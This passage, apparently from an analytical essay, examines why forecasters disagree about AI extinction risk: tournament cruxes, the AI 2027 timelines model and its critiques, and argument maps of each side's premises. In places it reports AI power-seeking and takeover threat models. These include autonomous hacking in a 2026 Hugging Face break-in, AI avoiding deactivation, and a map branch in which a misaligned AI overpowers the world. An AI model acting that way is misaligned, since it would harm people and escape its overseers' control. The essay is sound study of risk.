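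Rosenberg and colleagues think this is mostly not deference, though it looks like it. Participants probably assumed that if people whose reasoning they trusted had changed their minds by 2030, some new evidence would have persuaded them. For now, each side is relying on different peers, whose opinions stand in for arguments that nobody has heard yet. Once those arguments exist, participants can examine them directly, and Yudkowsky's reasoning about authority implies that the peers' opinions will then add little.

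The question about alignment researchers was also the one most likely to widen the disagreement between the groups. Riley, who put the risk at 30%, would have lowered that to 15% if the researchers became less worried and raised it to 33.8% if they did not. Claire, a sceptic who put it at one in a billion, would not have moved either way. Both thought the researchers would probably not change their minds, so they could expect the gap between them to grow from 30 percentage points to about 33. Claire's figure is probably the typing error that a sceptic later corrected to one in a million, but the correction would barely change the gap.

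### Agreement over a thousand years

The organisers found much more agreement when they asked about a longer period and a wider range of harm. At a participant's suggestion, they listed several bad outcomes: extinction caused by AI, a fall of more than half in the human population, and average well-being below 4 on a 10-point scale. The median country scored about 5.7 on that scale in 2020–2022. These are the median probabilities that at least one of the outcomes would happen in each period.

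| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None in the next 1,000 years | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group gave a 40% chance of a bad outcome within a thousand years, and the sceptics gave 30%. Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that much of the disagreement is about timing. Both groups thought it about 90% likely that by 2100 AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic said 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics said this would never happen.

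Sceptics gave several reasons for the 400-year difference. Some important tasks might still need people, as happened with self-driving cars, and robots might lag behind software. Companies and governments might also choose not to use powerful AI widely. The median sceptic gave that last possibility a 20% chance by 2100, compared with 4% for the concerned group.

The agreement on 30% and 40% is weaker than it looks, because the two groups had different disasters in mind. The concerned group's medians for three routes to extinction by 2100 add up to 15.5%, and the sceptics' to less than 0.1%. Most of the sceptics' 7.6% came from futures in which people survive but live badly, because others use AI to oppress them or because AI lowers their well-being without anyone intending it. The sceptics still thought AI might well go wrong, and several said that even a 1% chance of extinction was alarmingly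 high. There is also no evidence that anyone can forecast a thousand years ahead, as many participants admitted.

The two groups still disagreed when the question included catastrophes that left survivors. When the organisers asked how likely AI was to kill more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median concerned participant gave 32% and the median sceptic 1%.

### Different starting points

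Both groups accepted that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but they disagreed about which claim was extraordinary. The sceptics reasoned from how slowly the world usually changes and how humanity has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group started from the extinction of many large mammals on most continents after humans arrived, and thought it would be surprising if people kept their position in the world alongside something much cleverer.

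Teshi, in the concerned group, described two ways of calculating the risk. Sceptics list the things that must go wrong for humanity to die out and multiply their probabilities, which gives a low probability of extinction. The concerned list the things that must go right for humanity to survive, and get a low probability of survival. Soares and Carlsmith had run into the same problem, and the project did not solve it.

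Rosenberg and colleagues also found the concerned group more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. One reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary asked whether concerned people reason this way on other subjects, since doing it only for AI might be special pleading. The organisers list this as a question for future research. Another reader suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history needs a theory to explain it, so the difference might come from the position itself rather than the people who hold it.

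A third commenter accepted that explanation but pointed out that long arguments about the future are usually wrong. The commenter also thought the concerned group had more at stake. If its members are right, they may be among the most important people in history, while superforecasters would lose little by raising their estimates to 2% or 3%. This difference in stakes is a fair reason to give the group's 20% estimate less weight as testimony, but it doesn't show that any step in the argument for high risk is wrong. Superforecasters have some stake too, because their reputation depends on methods that rely heavily on precedent.

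### A separate search for better questions

A weak set of cruxes could have made the near-term disagreement look smaller than it was. The institute looked for better ones in a separate study, also funded by Open Philanthropy, that ran from May 2022 to October 2023. In the interviews for *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters named plausible events that would change their estimate of the probability of extinction by AI. The interviewers followed each answer by asking what might happen next, and the results were turned into 75 forecasting questions.

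Eight superforecasters then rated a selection of these questions along with ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites. Among questions about 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative as those from the websites. The best question, about large numbers of deaths caused by AI and an ineffective response, provided 6.3% of the maximum value of information, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the websites. Another informative question was whether AI systems would, for example, freeze the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year.

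Interviewing people about what would change their minds therefore seems to work better than relying on popular questions. But popular questions were a weak comparison, since people on forecasting websites mostly choose questions that interest them in their own right. The raters were all fairly sceptical superforecasters and the experts were all highly concerned, so the study can't separate the effect of expertise from that of already being worried. Even the study's best question reduced the raters' uncertainty by only about 6%.

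### The cruxes in late 2026

One of the 2023 cruxes has almost certainly come true already. The organisers asked whether by 2030 an AI system would be "responsible for the solution" to any of Hilbert's unsolved problems, any of the unsolved Millennium Prize problems, or the Collatz conjecture. An AI counts as responsible if researchers at Open Philanthropy judge that people identified the "key pieces" of the solution by prompting it.

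On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a Millennium Prize problem about the distribution of prime numbers. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) explains that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument.

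A strict judge might question whether one crucial suggestion counts as the "key pieces". But Williams also mentions that OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another Millennium Prize problem, in September. The panel would probably have to reject both examples to answer no.

The concerned group had given this a 10% chance and the sceptics 20%. Both estimates were too low, but the sceptics' was closer. The Olympiad result had favoured the tournament's experts, so the two surprises support opposite conclusions about whom to trust on AI progress.

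The solution should hardly change the participants' views on extinction, judging by their own forecasts. The median concerned participant put the probability at 20% with a solution and 23.75% without one, and the median sceptic put it at 0.12% and 0.10%. Williams asks in a subtitle whether the proof is a "coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI", and most participants on both sides would apparently have said no in 2023.

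They may not react this way now, because they spent only about ten minutes on the question and it asked about 2030. A solution in 2026 is stronger evidence of rapid progress than one just before the deadline.

People are also poor judges of what will change their minds. The median concerned participant expected to lower their forecast by only about three points if the United States adopted at least four of twelve proposed AI policies. Yet during the project, three members of the group lowered theirs by 3, 5 and 30 points after much weaker signs of political interest. The time spent on a question also mattered. The concerned group's median forecast if two AI disasters occurred, the second worse than the first, was 37% after ten minutes' thought but 17% in the one-hour version. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

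Several other cruxes can't be settled early because of how the organisers worded them. The tournament's superforecasters have to answer a new survey in 2030, and the questions about public concern and political polarisation depend on polls dated 1 January 2030. The economic growth question depends on average growth over the whole period from 2023 to 2030.

The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face is relevant to two more questions but settles neither. The METR question requires METR or a similar group to conclude that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources effectively and avoid deactivation outside a controlled environment. METR's count of the agents involved in the break-in is not a conclusion about all three abilities.

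The other question was whether a developer would try to disable or destroy one of its systems that cost at least $10 million to build, after the system showed "power-seeking behavior". The organisers list autonomous hacking as such behaviour, which fits the break-in well. But for the answer to be yes, the developer must also have tried to disable or destroy the system, and OpenAI's two-week pause in some of its training doesn't show that it did.

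## The AI 2027 forecast and its critics

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published AI 2027, a month-by-month scenario in which AI automates AI research and becomes superintelligent before the end of 2027. In one of its two endings, AI kills everyone. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had put the risk at 65% in his review of Carlsmith's report, led the project. Eli Lifland, another of Carlsmith's reviewers, built much of the forecast behind the scenario. The project released its assumptions and code and offered to pay people who found mistakes, so critics could check the forecast line by line.

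The title misled many readers. The team considered 2027 the most likely single year, but Kokotajlo's median was 2028, meaning he saw an even chance of the change coming by then, and his colleagues' medians were later. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post by the blogger Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, suggests treating it as an "80th percentile fast scenario", meaning only about a fifth of possible futures would be faster.

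### How the model produced a date

The forecast's first milestone was a "superhuman coder". *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) defined this as an AI system that does the coding in AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer. The company must also be able to run 30 copies of it for every human research engineer, using 5% of its computing power.

Their simpler method extended a trend that METR had measured. METR gives AI systems software tasks and records how long skilled people take over the same tasks. A system's 80% time horizon is the length of task at which it succeeds 80% of the time. In early 2025 the best public model's horizon was 15 minutes. To get from there to a date, Lifland and Jurkovic went through these steps:

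1. They estimated the time horizon a superhuman coder needs. Lifland's median was 10 years and Jurkovic's was six weeks.
2. They estimated how quickly the horizon was doubling. They chose 4.5 months, between the 7 months METR had found for 2019–2025 and the 3.5 months it had found since 2024.
3. They considered whether the doublings would speed up. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each would take as long as the last, 45% that each would take 10% less time, and 10% that each would take 10% more.
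4. They added about four months for making the system fast and cheap, and subtracted about one because companies have better models than they have released.
5. They shortened the result to allow for AI speeding up AI research along the way.

They gave a range for most of these numbers, and a computer drew values from the ranges thousands of times, producing a date each time. The median of Lifland's dates was August 2027.

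A second method, which Lifland preferred, began with RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. He and Jurkovic estimated when AI would match the best humans on it, then added time for the ways real work is harder than the test. They also asked forecasters from the company FutureSearch for estimates. Jurkovic allowed 3 months for AI to learn to work without detailed instructions and automatic feedback, Lifland allowed 6 and FutureSearch allowed 18. Because their estimates differed, the same method gave medians of 2027, 2028 and 2032, respectively.

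Finally, each forecaster adjusted for whatever the models had left out, such as politics. Lifland's overall median was 2030, one to three years later than the medians from his two models. Anyone can rerun the code, but readers have to take the forecasters' word for this last adjustment.

### The critics and what they had at stake

The authors had obvious stakes. Donations and grants pay for all of the project's work, according to the wiki page *AI Futures Project*, and because the forecast has a year in its title, the group will be embarrassed if 2027 passes uneventfully. Their critics' stakes varied.

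FutureSearch had its name on the forecast, so it had a reason to distance itself from a date it thought too early. In *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch's forecasters explained why their overall median was 2033. They added about a year because governments might intervene, China might invade Taiwan, and leading companies might stumble or put other products first. Readers can assess these reasons without knowing FutureSearch's motives. The models did assume, for example, that no government would slow AI down.

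Another forum post, *Comments on AI 2027*, criticized the second method. The writer argued that people are bad at listing the skills a job requires, so forecasters discover new gaps when AI closes the known ones. A reply from the AI 2027 side said that earlier benchmarks had more obviously fallen short of superhuman coding, but accepted that the history of chess was a warning, since people once thought only a general intelligence could play it well. Lifland had allowed 5.5 months for unforeseen gaps and FutureSearch almost 15, with little basis for either number.

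Peter Johnson sent suggestions that led Lifland to revise both models in May 2025. In June the pseudonymous writer titotal published a long critique of the code and the reasoning behind it. The AI Futures Project later paid Johnson and titotal $500 each.

titotal claims to be a physicist, and readers can't verify this or find out who employs titotal. One reader, in *The practical value of flawed models*, observed that titotal often writes to disprove "rationalists", the community that grew up around Yudkowsky's essays and the forum LessWrong. A writer with that habit has a reputation to protect too. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, was grateful for the critique's substance but objected to its calling the model "bad" in the title.

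### Doublings that speed up

titotal's main target was the assumption that each doubling might take 10% less time than the one before. If the first takes 4.5 months, the second takes 4.05 and the third about 3.6. Even infinitely many doublings then take only

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months.

The time horizon would become infinite after 45 months, around the end of 2028. This calculation doesn't use the starting horizon of 15 minutes. The table shows how long it would take to get from three starting points to Lifland's threshold of 10 years, or 20,000 working hours, and leaves out the other steps of the model.

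| Starting time horizon | Doublings needed | Time if every doubling takes 4.5 months | Time if each takes 10% less than the last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 16.3 | 73 months | 37 months |
| 1 second | 26.1 | 117 months | 42 months |
| 15 nanoseconds | 52.1 | 234 months | 45 months |

If the starting point were 60 billion times lower, the superhuman coder would arrive more than 13 years later on the steady curve, but only eight months later on the accelerating one. Such a short delay looks absurd, since an AI that could manage only 15-nanosecond tasks would be useless.

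In late 2025, *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model* argued in reply that anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. According to the response, doublings get easier because AI systems get more capable, so the doubling time should be 4.5 months when the horizon reaches 15 minutes, whenever that happens. Under this rule, a system starting at 15 nanoseconds would need 16 years for its first doubling and about 160 years to reach 15 minutes.

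This is a good answer to the example, but it doesn't address the weakness the example revealed. On the accelerating curve, the date depends mostly on the current doubling time and on the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and Lifland and Jurkovic had very little evidence for the 10%. Going from 15 minutes to 10 years would take 51 months instead of 37 if each doubling took 5% less time, and 28 months if each took 15% less. The April version of the model treated the 10% as fixed.

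METR's data could not settle the matter either. titotal drew several curves that fit the data about equally well but gave very different dates. The forecasters agreed with this part of the critique and wrote that it would have fit in on their own blog.

AI 2027 relied instead on two theoretical arguments. The first is that an AI better than people at every task, however long, would have an infinite time horizon. If such an AI will ever exist, the curve must eventually rise faster than an exponential, because an exponential never reaches infinity. The second is that long projects all draw on the same few skills, such as planning and noticing mistakes. An AI that has learned these well enough for a one-year project may need little more for a two-year project, whereas short tasks require many separate pieces of knowledge.

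The first argument is sound if one accepts METR's way of measuring tasks by how long people take. However, it doesn't show when the curve starts to bend, and a forecast for 2027 depends on that timing. Lifland's intuition was that the bend would become substantial at horizons of weeks to months. He also estimated the difficulty of various doublings without looking at what his estimates implied. Comparing hours with weeks suggested that each doubling takes about 7% less effort than the last, while comparing weeks with years suggested 30%. He concluded that the model's curve was probably too steep early on and not steep enough later.

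### What the authors conceded

titotal also ran the model backwards. A model of accelerating progress should give sensible results for the past, but this one implied that in earlier years AI had made AI research slower than it would have been without any AI. That is impossible on the authors' definition, which compares research with AI to research without it.

The cause was a bug. The model assumed that AI was already making progress 1.1 times as fast and that a superhuman coder would make it 8.5 times as fast, and it had to fill in the values between. The code used the geometric mean for the halfway point:

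√(1.1 × 8.5) = 3.06.

Lifland had meant to apply this only to the part of the speed above 1, which AI adds:

1 + √(0.1 × 7.5) = 1.87.

A bug in the code greatly exaggerated how much AI would help before the superhuman coder arrived. Fixing it moved the median date nine months later. The fix also made the accelerating curve match METR's past data much better. The authors attributed this largely to luck, because they hadn't tested the fit before publishing.

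They conceded several other points. One of their arguments for the accelerating curve, about the shrinking delay between training a model and releasing it, was mistaken. A graph they had circulated widely did not come from the model, and its code had a separate bug. The published description of the second method had not made clear that forecasters used their own judgement, rather than the curve fitted to the data, to estimate when AI would master RE-Bench. The authors added a disclaimer that the forecast "relies substantially on intuitive judgment". titotal had wrongly accused them of leaving a parameter out of their write-up, and retracted the accusation when they pointed out the mistake.

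After thinking about it more, the AI 2027 forecasters believed they should have given the accelerating curve a probability above 45%, which moved them away from titotal's position.

They also rejected titotal's advice that nobody should base life decisions on such a model. They replied that someone deciding whether to go to law school has to make some assumption about when AI will be able to do a lawyer's work, and that a flawed model is better than "vibes" alone. The example shows that people need an estimate, not that this model's estimate is better than a rough guess with a wide range. The authors agreed with titotal that plans should work under extreme uncertainty, but thought such plans must allow for AI arriving very soon.

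Johnson's suggestions had a larger effect than fixing the bug titotal found. They moved the simpler model's median from August 2027 to February 2029, mostly by improving how it handled diminishing returns in research. With both changes, the median became November 2029, and the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. These corrections could be made without knowing anything about either critic.

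The authors' personal forecasts for AGI, by which they meant AI better than top experts at virtually everything, moved less directly. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives their median forecasts and the reasons for most of the changes.

| When | Kokotajlo | Lifland | Reasons given |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 | Lifland: the original models, with an allowance for error |
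| July–August 2025 | End of 2029 | 2033 | Kokotajlo: a conversation with the researcher Ryan Greenblatt. Lifland: corrections to the model, and signs that AI tools could slow programmers down |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 | Kokotajlo: slower progress than in the scenario. Lifland: early results from a rebuilt model |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 | The rebuilt model, with adjustments |

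Criticism was one reason Lifland moved his forecast from 2031 to 2033, but the rebuilt model and slower progress also pushed the dates back. Several newspapers overstated the change. They compared 2027, which the authors had earlier considered the most likely year, with a later median, so part of the apparent change came from comparing two different statistics.

### The statement with the "normal technology" authors

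Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, two Princeton computer scientists, published the essay *AI as Normal Technology* in the same month as AI 2027. They argued that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. They had already written a book called *AI Snake Oil*, so they had a stake in scepticism. Readers tended to treat the two publications as opposites.

In November 2025, Kapoor and Narayanan published a joint article in the magazine Asterisk with Kokotajlo, Lifland and Thomas Larsen, three of the people who wrote AI 2027. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* (Kapoor, Narayanan and colleagues, 2025) uses "we" where the five agree and names who believes what where they disagree. Kahneman's protocol for adversarial collaboration also ends in a shared article with the disagreements marked, but it includes an arbiter and an experiment. The five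 writers compared their existing beliefs without testing them.

The AI 2027 forecasters and Kapoor and colleagues agreed on more than their readers might have expected. Both groups thought that until "strong AGI" exists, if it ever does, AI will behave like a normal technology and people will use it as a tool. They expected that AI systems will probably score close to the maximum on existing benchmarks by 2028, but agreed that a high score doesn't mean AI can do the corresponding job. They also agreed that in 2029 AI could still be failing at routine tasks because of rare errors, and be unsuitable where mistakes are very serious. Their policy priorities overlapped considerably.

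The two sides agree about a world without strong AGI, but they disagree about whether strong AGI is coming. AI 2027 predicted that AI would radically transform the world within a decade, possibly with superintelligence, microscopic factories and swarms of solar collectors around the sun. It predicted that progress would speed up sharply once AI automated AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan expected gradual economic growth of the kind earlier inventions had brought.

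This points to a crux that people can investigate before 2100, namely whether automating AI research makes AI progress much faster. Unlike the questions in the 2022 tournament, it might also separate the two camps fairly soon. In the joint article, neither side had to commit in advance to how large a speed-up would count.

### The November 2026 update

By early 2026, AI seemed to be progressing more slowly than the scenario had predicted. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) calculated that AI had advanced at about 65% of the predicted pace on the measures they could quantify. They later raised this figure to about 75%.

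Their dates nevertheless began to move earlier. In April, Kokotajlo moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, according to AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). An automated coder exists once a leading company would rather lay off all its human programmers than give up AI for programming. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead wrote in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) that forecasting from time horizons had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knew what horizon an automated coder needed and people disagreed strongly about whether the doublings would speed up. titotal had made the second point 14 months earlier. Lifland and his coauthors now preferred to extrapolate how much AI was speeding up programmers at AI companies.

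On 10 November they shortened their forecasts much more sharply. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. A company with such a system would do better relying on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. In August even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given only a 50% chance that it would arrive before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They now think there is about an even chance that AI will stop failing at routine work before the date in the joint article.

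They named a METR report of 5 November as the biggest single reason. METR had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic, with access to internal data and staff. It estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on an index that combines many test scores. The Chinese news report 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) gives a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for this figure, and a range of 1.1 to 2.9 under different assumptions about how hard the tests are. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Progress due to AI would then be

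1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72

times as fast as the historical rate, which is the 1.7 that Lifland and colleagues used. By their reckoning, this put the acceleration five months ahead of the original scenario. But if the true increase were 1.1, at the bottom of METR's wider range, the same calculation would give only 1.08.

Less than three months earlier, the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's own model had implied a less than 4% chance of an AI speed-up of at least 1.7 by November 2026. Lifland and colleagues responded partly by keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure. In these, the median date for the superhuman AI researcher was February 2027. When they also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the dates became later.

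Filtering a model in this way makes sense if the model is right and something unlikely has happened. But a surprise that large is also evidence that the model is wrong. Suppose someone is 90% sure of a model that gives an event a 4% chance, and thinks the event has a 30% chance if the model is wrong. If the event happens, they should then be only about 55% sure of the model. The authors looked for what had gone wrong with their model but reached no firm conclusion.

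They also tried several simpler extrapolations, most of which gave dates between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These add less support than one might expect from so many estimates, because several use recent data from the same company, and one relies on employees' reports of how much AI helps them, which the forecasters admit may be too optimistic.

New evidence shifted the authors' forecast more in a few days than a year and a half of criticism and model-building had, and in the opposite direction. It does not rebut titotal's objection to the accelerating curve, but one of the simple methods assumed that progress would continue at its new speed, without accelerating further, and still gave a date in 2027.

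Anyone outside METR and Anthropic has to take much of the new evidence on trust. METR's independence is a reason to give its estimate more weight than a company's press release, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence for its conclusion that growth in computing power did not explain the acceleration. The 80% figure is explicitly a guess. Anthropic supplied the data, and METR published the report two weeks before the company's stock market listing on 19 November, when a reputation for rapid progress would have been valuable.

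Kapoor and Narayanan could accept the 1.9 figure and still doubt the date. Most of the tests in METR's index have clear goals and checkable answers, and both sides had agreed a year earlier that scoring high on tests is not the same as doing the job. The AI Futures forecast also depends on this progress carrying over to choosing research questions and judging results.

Other people changed their forecasts as well. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reported that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030, and that Paul Christiano thought AI might take over within 6 to 12 months. Christiano was one of the five researchers whose opinions were a crux in the 2023 adversarial collaboration. Mowshowitz also found many sceptics. Those who changed their forecasts were largely reacting to the same report, so their new forecasts should count as close to one piece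 of evidence.

The forecasters called for an industry-wide pause, followed by an international agreement. Their recommendation depends on both the 2027 date and their judgement that companies are not on track to make a superhuman AI researcher safe. A reader could accept either premise without the other, for example by sharing the concern about safety but thinking there is more time.

### What a pseudonym hides

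Most of titotal's critique is equally strong whoever wrote it. The sum of 45 months follows from the model's assumptions, and anyone can run the code backwards. If titotal turned out to be an executive at an AI company that wanted less regulation, the bug would still have shifted the forecast by nine months. The pseudonym may have helped, since the forecasters could not point to titotal's employer or funder and had to answer the arguments.

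But the reader who mentioned titotal's quarrel with rationalists already knew titotal's work, and had found an earlier article useful in several conversations. A writer can build up a record of good and bad work under a pseudonym, and titotal's record probably led people to take a long technical critique more seriously. This case therefore doesn't show how people would have received an equally good critique from a new account.

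Readers who ignore who made a critique lose most when they need to know what the critic chose to look for. The most consequential error titotal found had made the forecast too early. Someone who wanted to calm people down would search for errors of that kind and keep quiet about any that had made it too late. There is no sign that titotal did this, but checking titotal's job and investments could not rule it out. Changes that made the forecast earlier were also available. In his May revision, Lifland slightly raised the share of progress that comes from better software, which by itself moved the dates one to three months earlier.

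The pseudonym also matters for titotal's broader verdicts, such as the claim that the model was too weak to guide anyone's decisions. How much evidence a decision needs is a matter of judgement, so a reader might reasonably want to know whether the critic really is a physicist and what they would gain if people ignored the forecast.

Readers know who wrote METR's November report and how METR got its access, but they can't check the withheld evidence. The pseudonymous critic titotal published the calculations behind the critique, so an outsider can verify more of it than of the METR report, which moved the forecast to 2027.

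## Maps of the premises on each side

titotal's pseudonym hid one critic's name, but readers still knew that a single person had written the critique. An argument map can leave people out altogether, since it needs only boxes for the premises and arrows between them. A reader who doubts a premise can cross it out and see which conclusions lose their support, without deciding whether anyone was honest. Carlsmith's six premises already allow this, but they form one chain with one conclusion. A map can show several camps' arguments at once, including the premises they share.

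### Maps drawn by hand

Risk analysts have drawn diagrams of how AI could cause a catastrophe for at least a decade. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) adapted fault trees, which engineers use to trace the combinations of failures that could cause an accident.

In *Clarifying some key hypotheses in AI alignment* (2019), Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah mapped disagreements among alignment researchers. Their diagram presents each hypothesis as a question, with arrows from each possible answer to the dangers and research programmes it favours. One question is whether the first AGI will behave like a single agent pursuing goals. People who say yes have more reason to fear a superintelligence that resists correction, and to want something close to mathematical proof that a system is safe. People who say no may expect a collection of specialised AI services instead,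 and can plan to fix problems as they appear. Others think nobody understands "agency" well enough to answer yet, so the diagram also has arrows marked "Defer".

Cottier and Shah warned that the arrows stood for evidence, not proof, and that readers shouldn't follow them blindly. A commenter asked why one arrow led from goal-directed AGI to AI outcompeting humans economically. After only a few months, the author who replied was no longer certain of the original reason, but suggested a likely one. When the reason for an arrow isn't recorded, readers have only the author's word for it.

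Cottier and Shah's diagram left out premises that seemed uncontroversial within the AI safety community, such as "orthogonality", the idea that a highly intelligent system could have almost any goal. A sceptic might want to start with those. Another commenter pointed out that the diagram also left out the question of whether AI researchers would be careful by default.

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks project, led by Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander, set out to turn this diagram into a model that could calculate probabilities. The Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory paid for the first year, and a charitable fund linked to effective altruism later supported some of the team. The team reviewed the literature and consulted experts, according to the summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022).

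Their map begins with inputs such as progress in computer hardware, and ends with different kinds of catastrophe. In between are questions about how quickly AI will improve and whether safety research will succeed. One branch leads to a catastrophe in which a single AI project, or a coalition of them, overpowers everyone else. It requires three things:

1. A project becomes able to overpower the rest of the world.
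2. The project uses that ability, either because its AI seeks influence for its own purposes or because the people in charge tell it to.
3. The AI's goals, or those people's goals, are bad enough to cause an existential catastrophe.

Whether an AI seeks influence depends partly on instrumental convergence, the idea that Thorstad criticised. The map shows how much of the branch his criticism would remove. Suppose a reader gives the first step a 20% chance. If it happens, the reader sees a 40% chance that a misaligned AI takes over, and otherwise a 5% chance that people use the AI to cause a catastrophe. The total is

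0.2 × (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.05) = 0.086, or about 9%.

If Thorstad persuades the reader to lower the 40% to 4%, the total becomes

0.2 × (0.04 + 0.96 × 0.05) = 0.018, or about 2%.

More than half of the remaining risk comes from people, which his criticism of AI motives doesn't touch.

The team hoped to collect real probabilities from experts. In *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, they were still asking readers how to do this, and Englander wrote in a forum comment that they had not yet done much of the quantitative work. The 2022 report describes initial software that could accept such estimates, but the project doesn't appear to have published a full set.

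Drawing these maps by hand is slow. In *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks*, Meyer (2025) used language models to turn written arguments into networks of linked probabilities. Meyer reports that this cut weeks of work to minutes and succeeded on Carlsmith's report, but calls the extraction "imperfect" and the validation "preliminary".

### Five kinds of premise

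Language models also made it possible to map hundreds of interviews. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed what guests on the Lex Fridman podcast said about AI. Fridman interviews scientists, executives and other public figures, usually for two or three hours. Koçak and her colleagues work at business schools and declare no competing interests. They first posted the study in December 2025 and revised it in September 2026.

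They sorted premises into five types. The last column of the table shows how often guests left each type unstated.

| Type | What the premise is about | Example from the podcast | Unstated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual | What is or was the case | A perpetual motion machine is physically impossible | 9.1% |
| Forecast | What will happen | Superintelligence will emerge gradually | 4.9% |
| Causal | What leads to what | A personal AI assistant will block persuasive AI attacks, as a spam filter blocks spam | 32.3% |
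| Definitional | What counts as what | True connection means being deeply seen and understood | 39.7% |
| Evaluative | What is good or bad | Real human interaction is better than interaction with AI | 42.5% |

Three symbols link the premises. A plus sign (+) joins premises that work together, an arrow (⇒) points from premises to what they imply, and a caret (^) attaches a value judgement to the statement it judges. For example, a caret could link the claim that automation widens inequality to the claim that inequality is a serious harm.

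The interviews ran from April 2018 to March 2026. Koçak and colleagues had two language models, DeepSeek and Claude, do each task separately, and a third, GPT-4.1, compare their work and make the final decision. The models worked through these steps:

1. They summarised what each guest had said about AI's risks and effects on people.
2. From the summary, they listed the guest's conclusions and premises and linked them with the three symbols. They also added unstated premises that the argument needed, on the assumption that the guest was being coherent.
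3. They labelled each conclusion by topic and as optimistic, neutral or pessimistic.
4. They paired every optimistic conclusion on a topic with every pessimistic one from a different speaker, and asked whether the same person could hold both. If not, they looked for the premises that clashed.
5. They marked a clash as a "root" if it did not depend on any other clash. The rest were derivative, meaning they would disappear if the speakers settled a root.

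This produced 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, typically with about five premises each. For 76% of the conclusions, the argument included at least one premise the guest never stated.

Industry leaders on the podcast were more likely than academics to draw optimistic conclusions about AI, and less likely to draw pessimistic ones. This is weak evidence against Ng's charge that the largest companies spread fear for profit, although the figures cover all AI topics, not just extinction. Executives also have an obvious reason to speak well of their own products.

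### What the two sides disagree about

The guests drew 87 optimistic and 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk. Koçak and colleagues paired each optimistic conclusion with each pessimistic one, excluding pairs from the same speaker, which left 9,182 pairs. The models classified 7,526 of these (82%) as true conflicts. The share was only 37% in the debate about jobs and 26% in the debate about AI and human relationships, where many apparent opponents were making compatible points.

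The next table shows what kinds of premise the root disagreements were about. The figures in brackets are the shares expected if every type of premise were equally likely to cause a clash.

| Type of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40% (29%) | 38% (29%) | 42% (24%) |
| Forecast | 26% (11%) | 48% (19%) | 11% (12%) |
| Factual | 19% (39%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (34%) |
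| Evaluative | 11% (17%) | 7% (16%) | 30% (26%) |
| Definitional | 4% (5%) | 0.2% (2%) | 10% (4%) |

About two-thirds of the root disagreements on existential risk concerned causes or forecasts. The 2023 adversarial collaboration also traced much of the disagreement to long-term expectations. Values and definitions seem to matter more in the debate about relationships, but that debate had too few conclusions to show a statistically reliable difference from the expected shares.

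The revised version of *Why They Disagree* emphasizes forecasts, whereas the abstract of the earlier version traced disagreement about existential risk to causal premises, in particular whether AI systems do what their designers intend or develop in ways nobody planned. In the revised analysis, forecasts exceeded their expected share by 15 percentage points, and causal premises exceeded theirs by 11.5.

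Facts caused only half as many clashes as expected, but the two sides may still disagree about the evidence. Speakers tend to choose facts that nobody will dispute, such as the impossibility of perpetual motion. Each side may also cite only the studies that favour it. Their premises then don't contradict each other, so the map shows no factual disagreement, even if the whole dispute is about which studies to count.

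### LeCun and Yampolskiy

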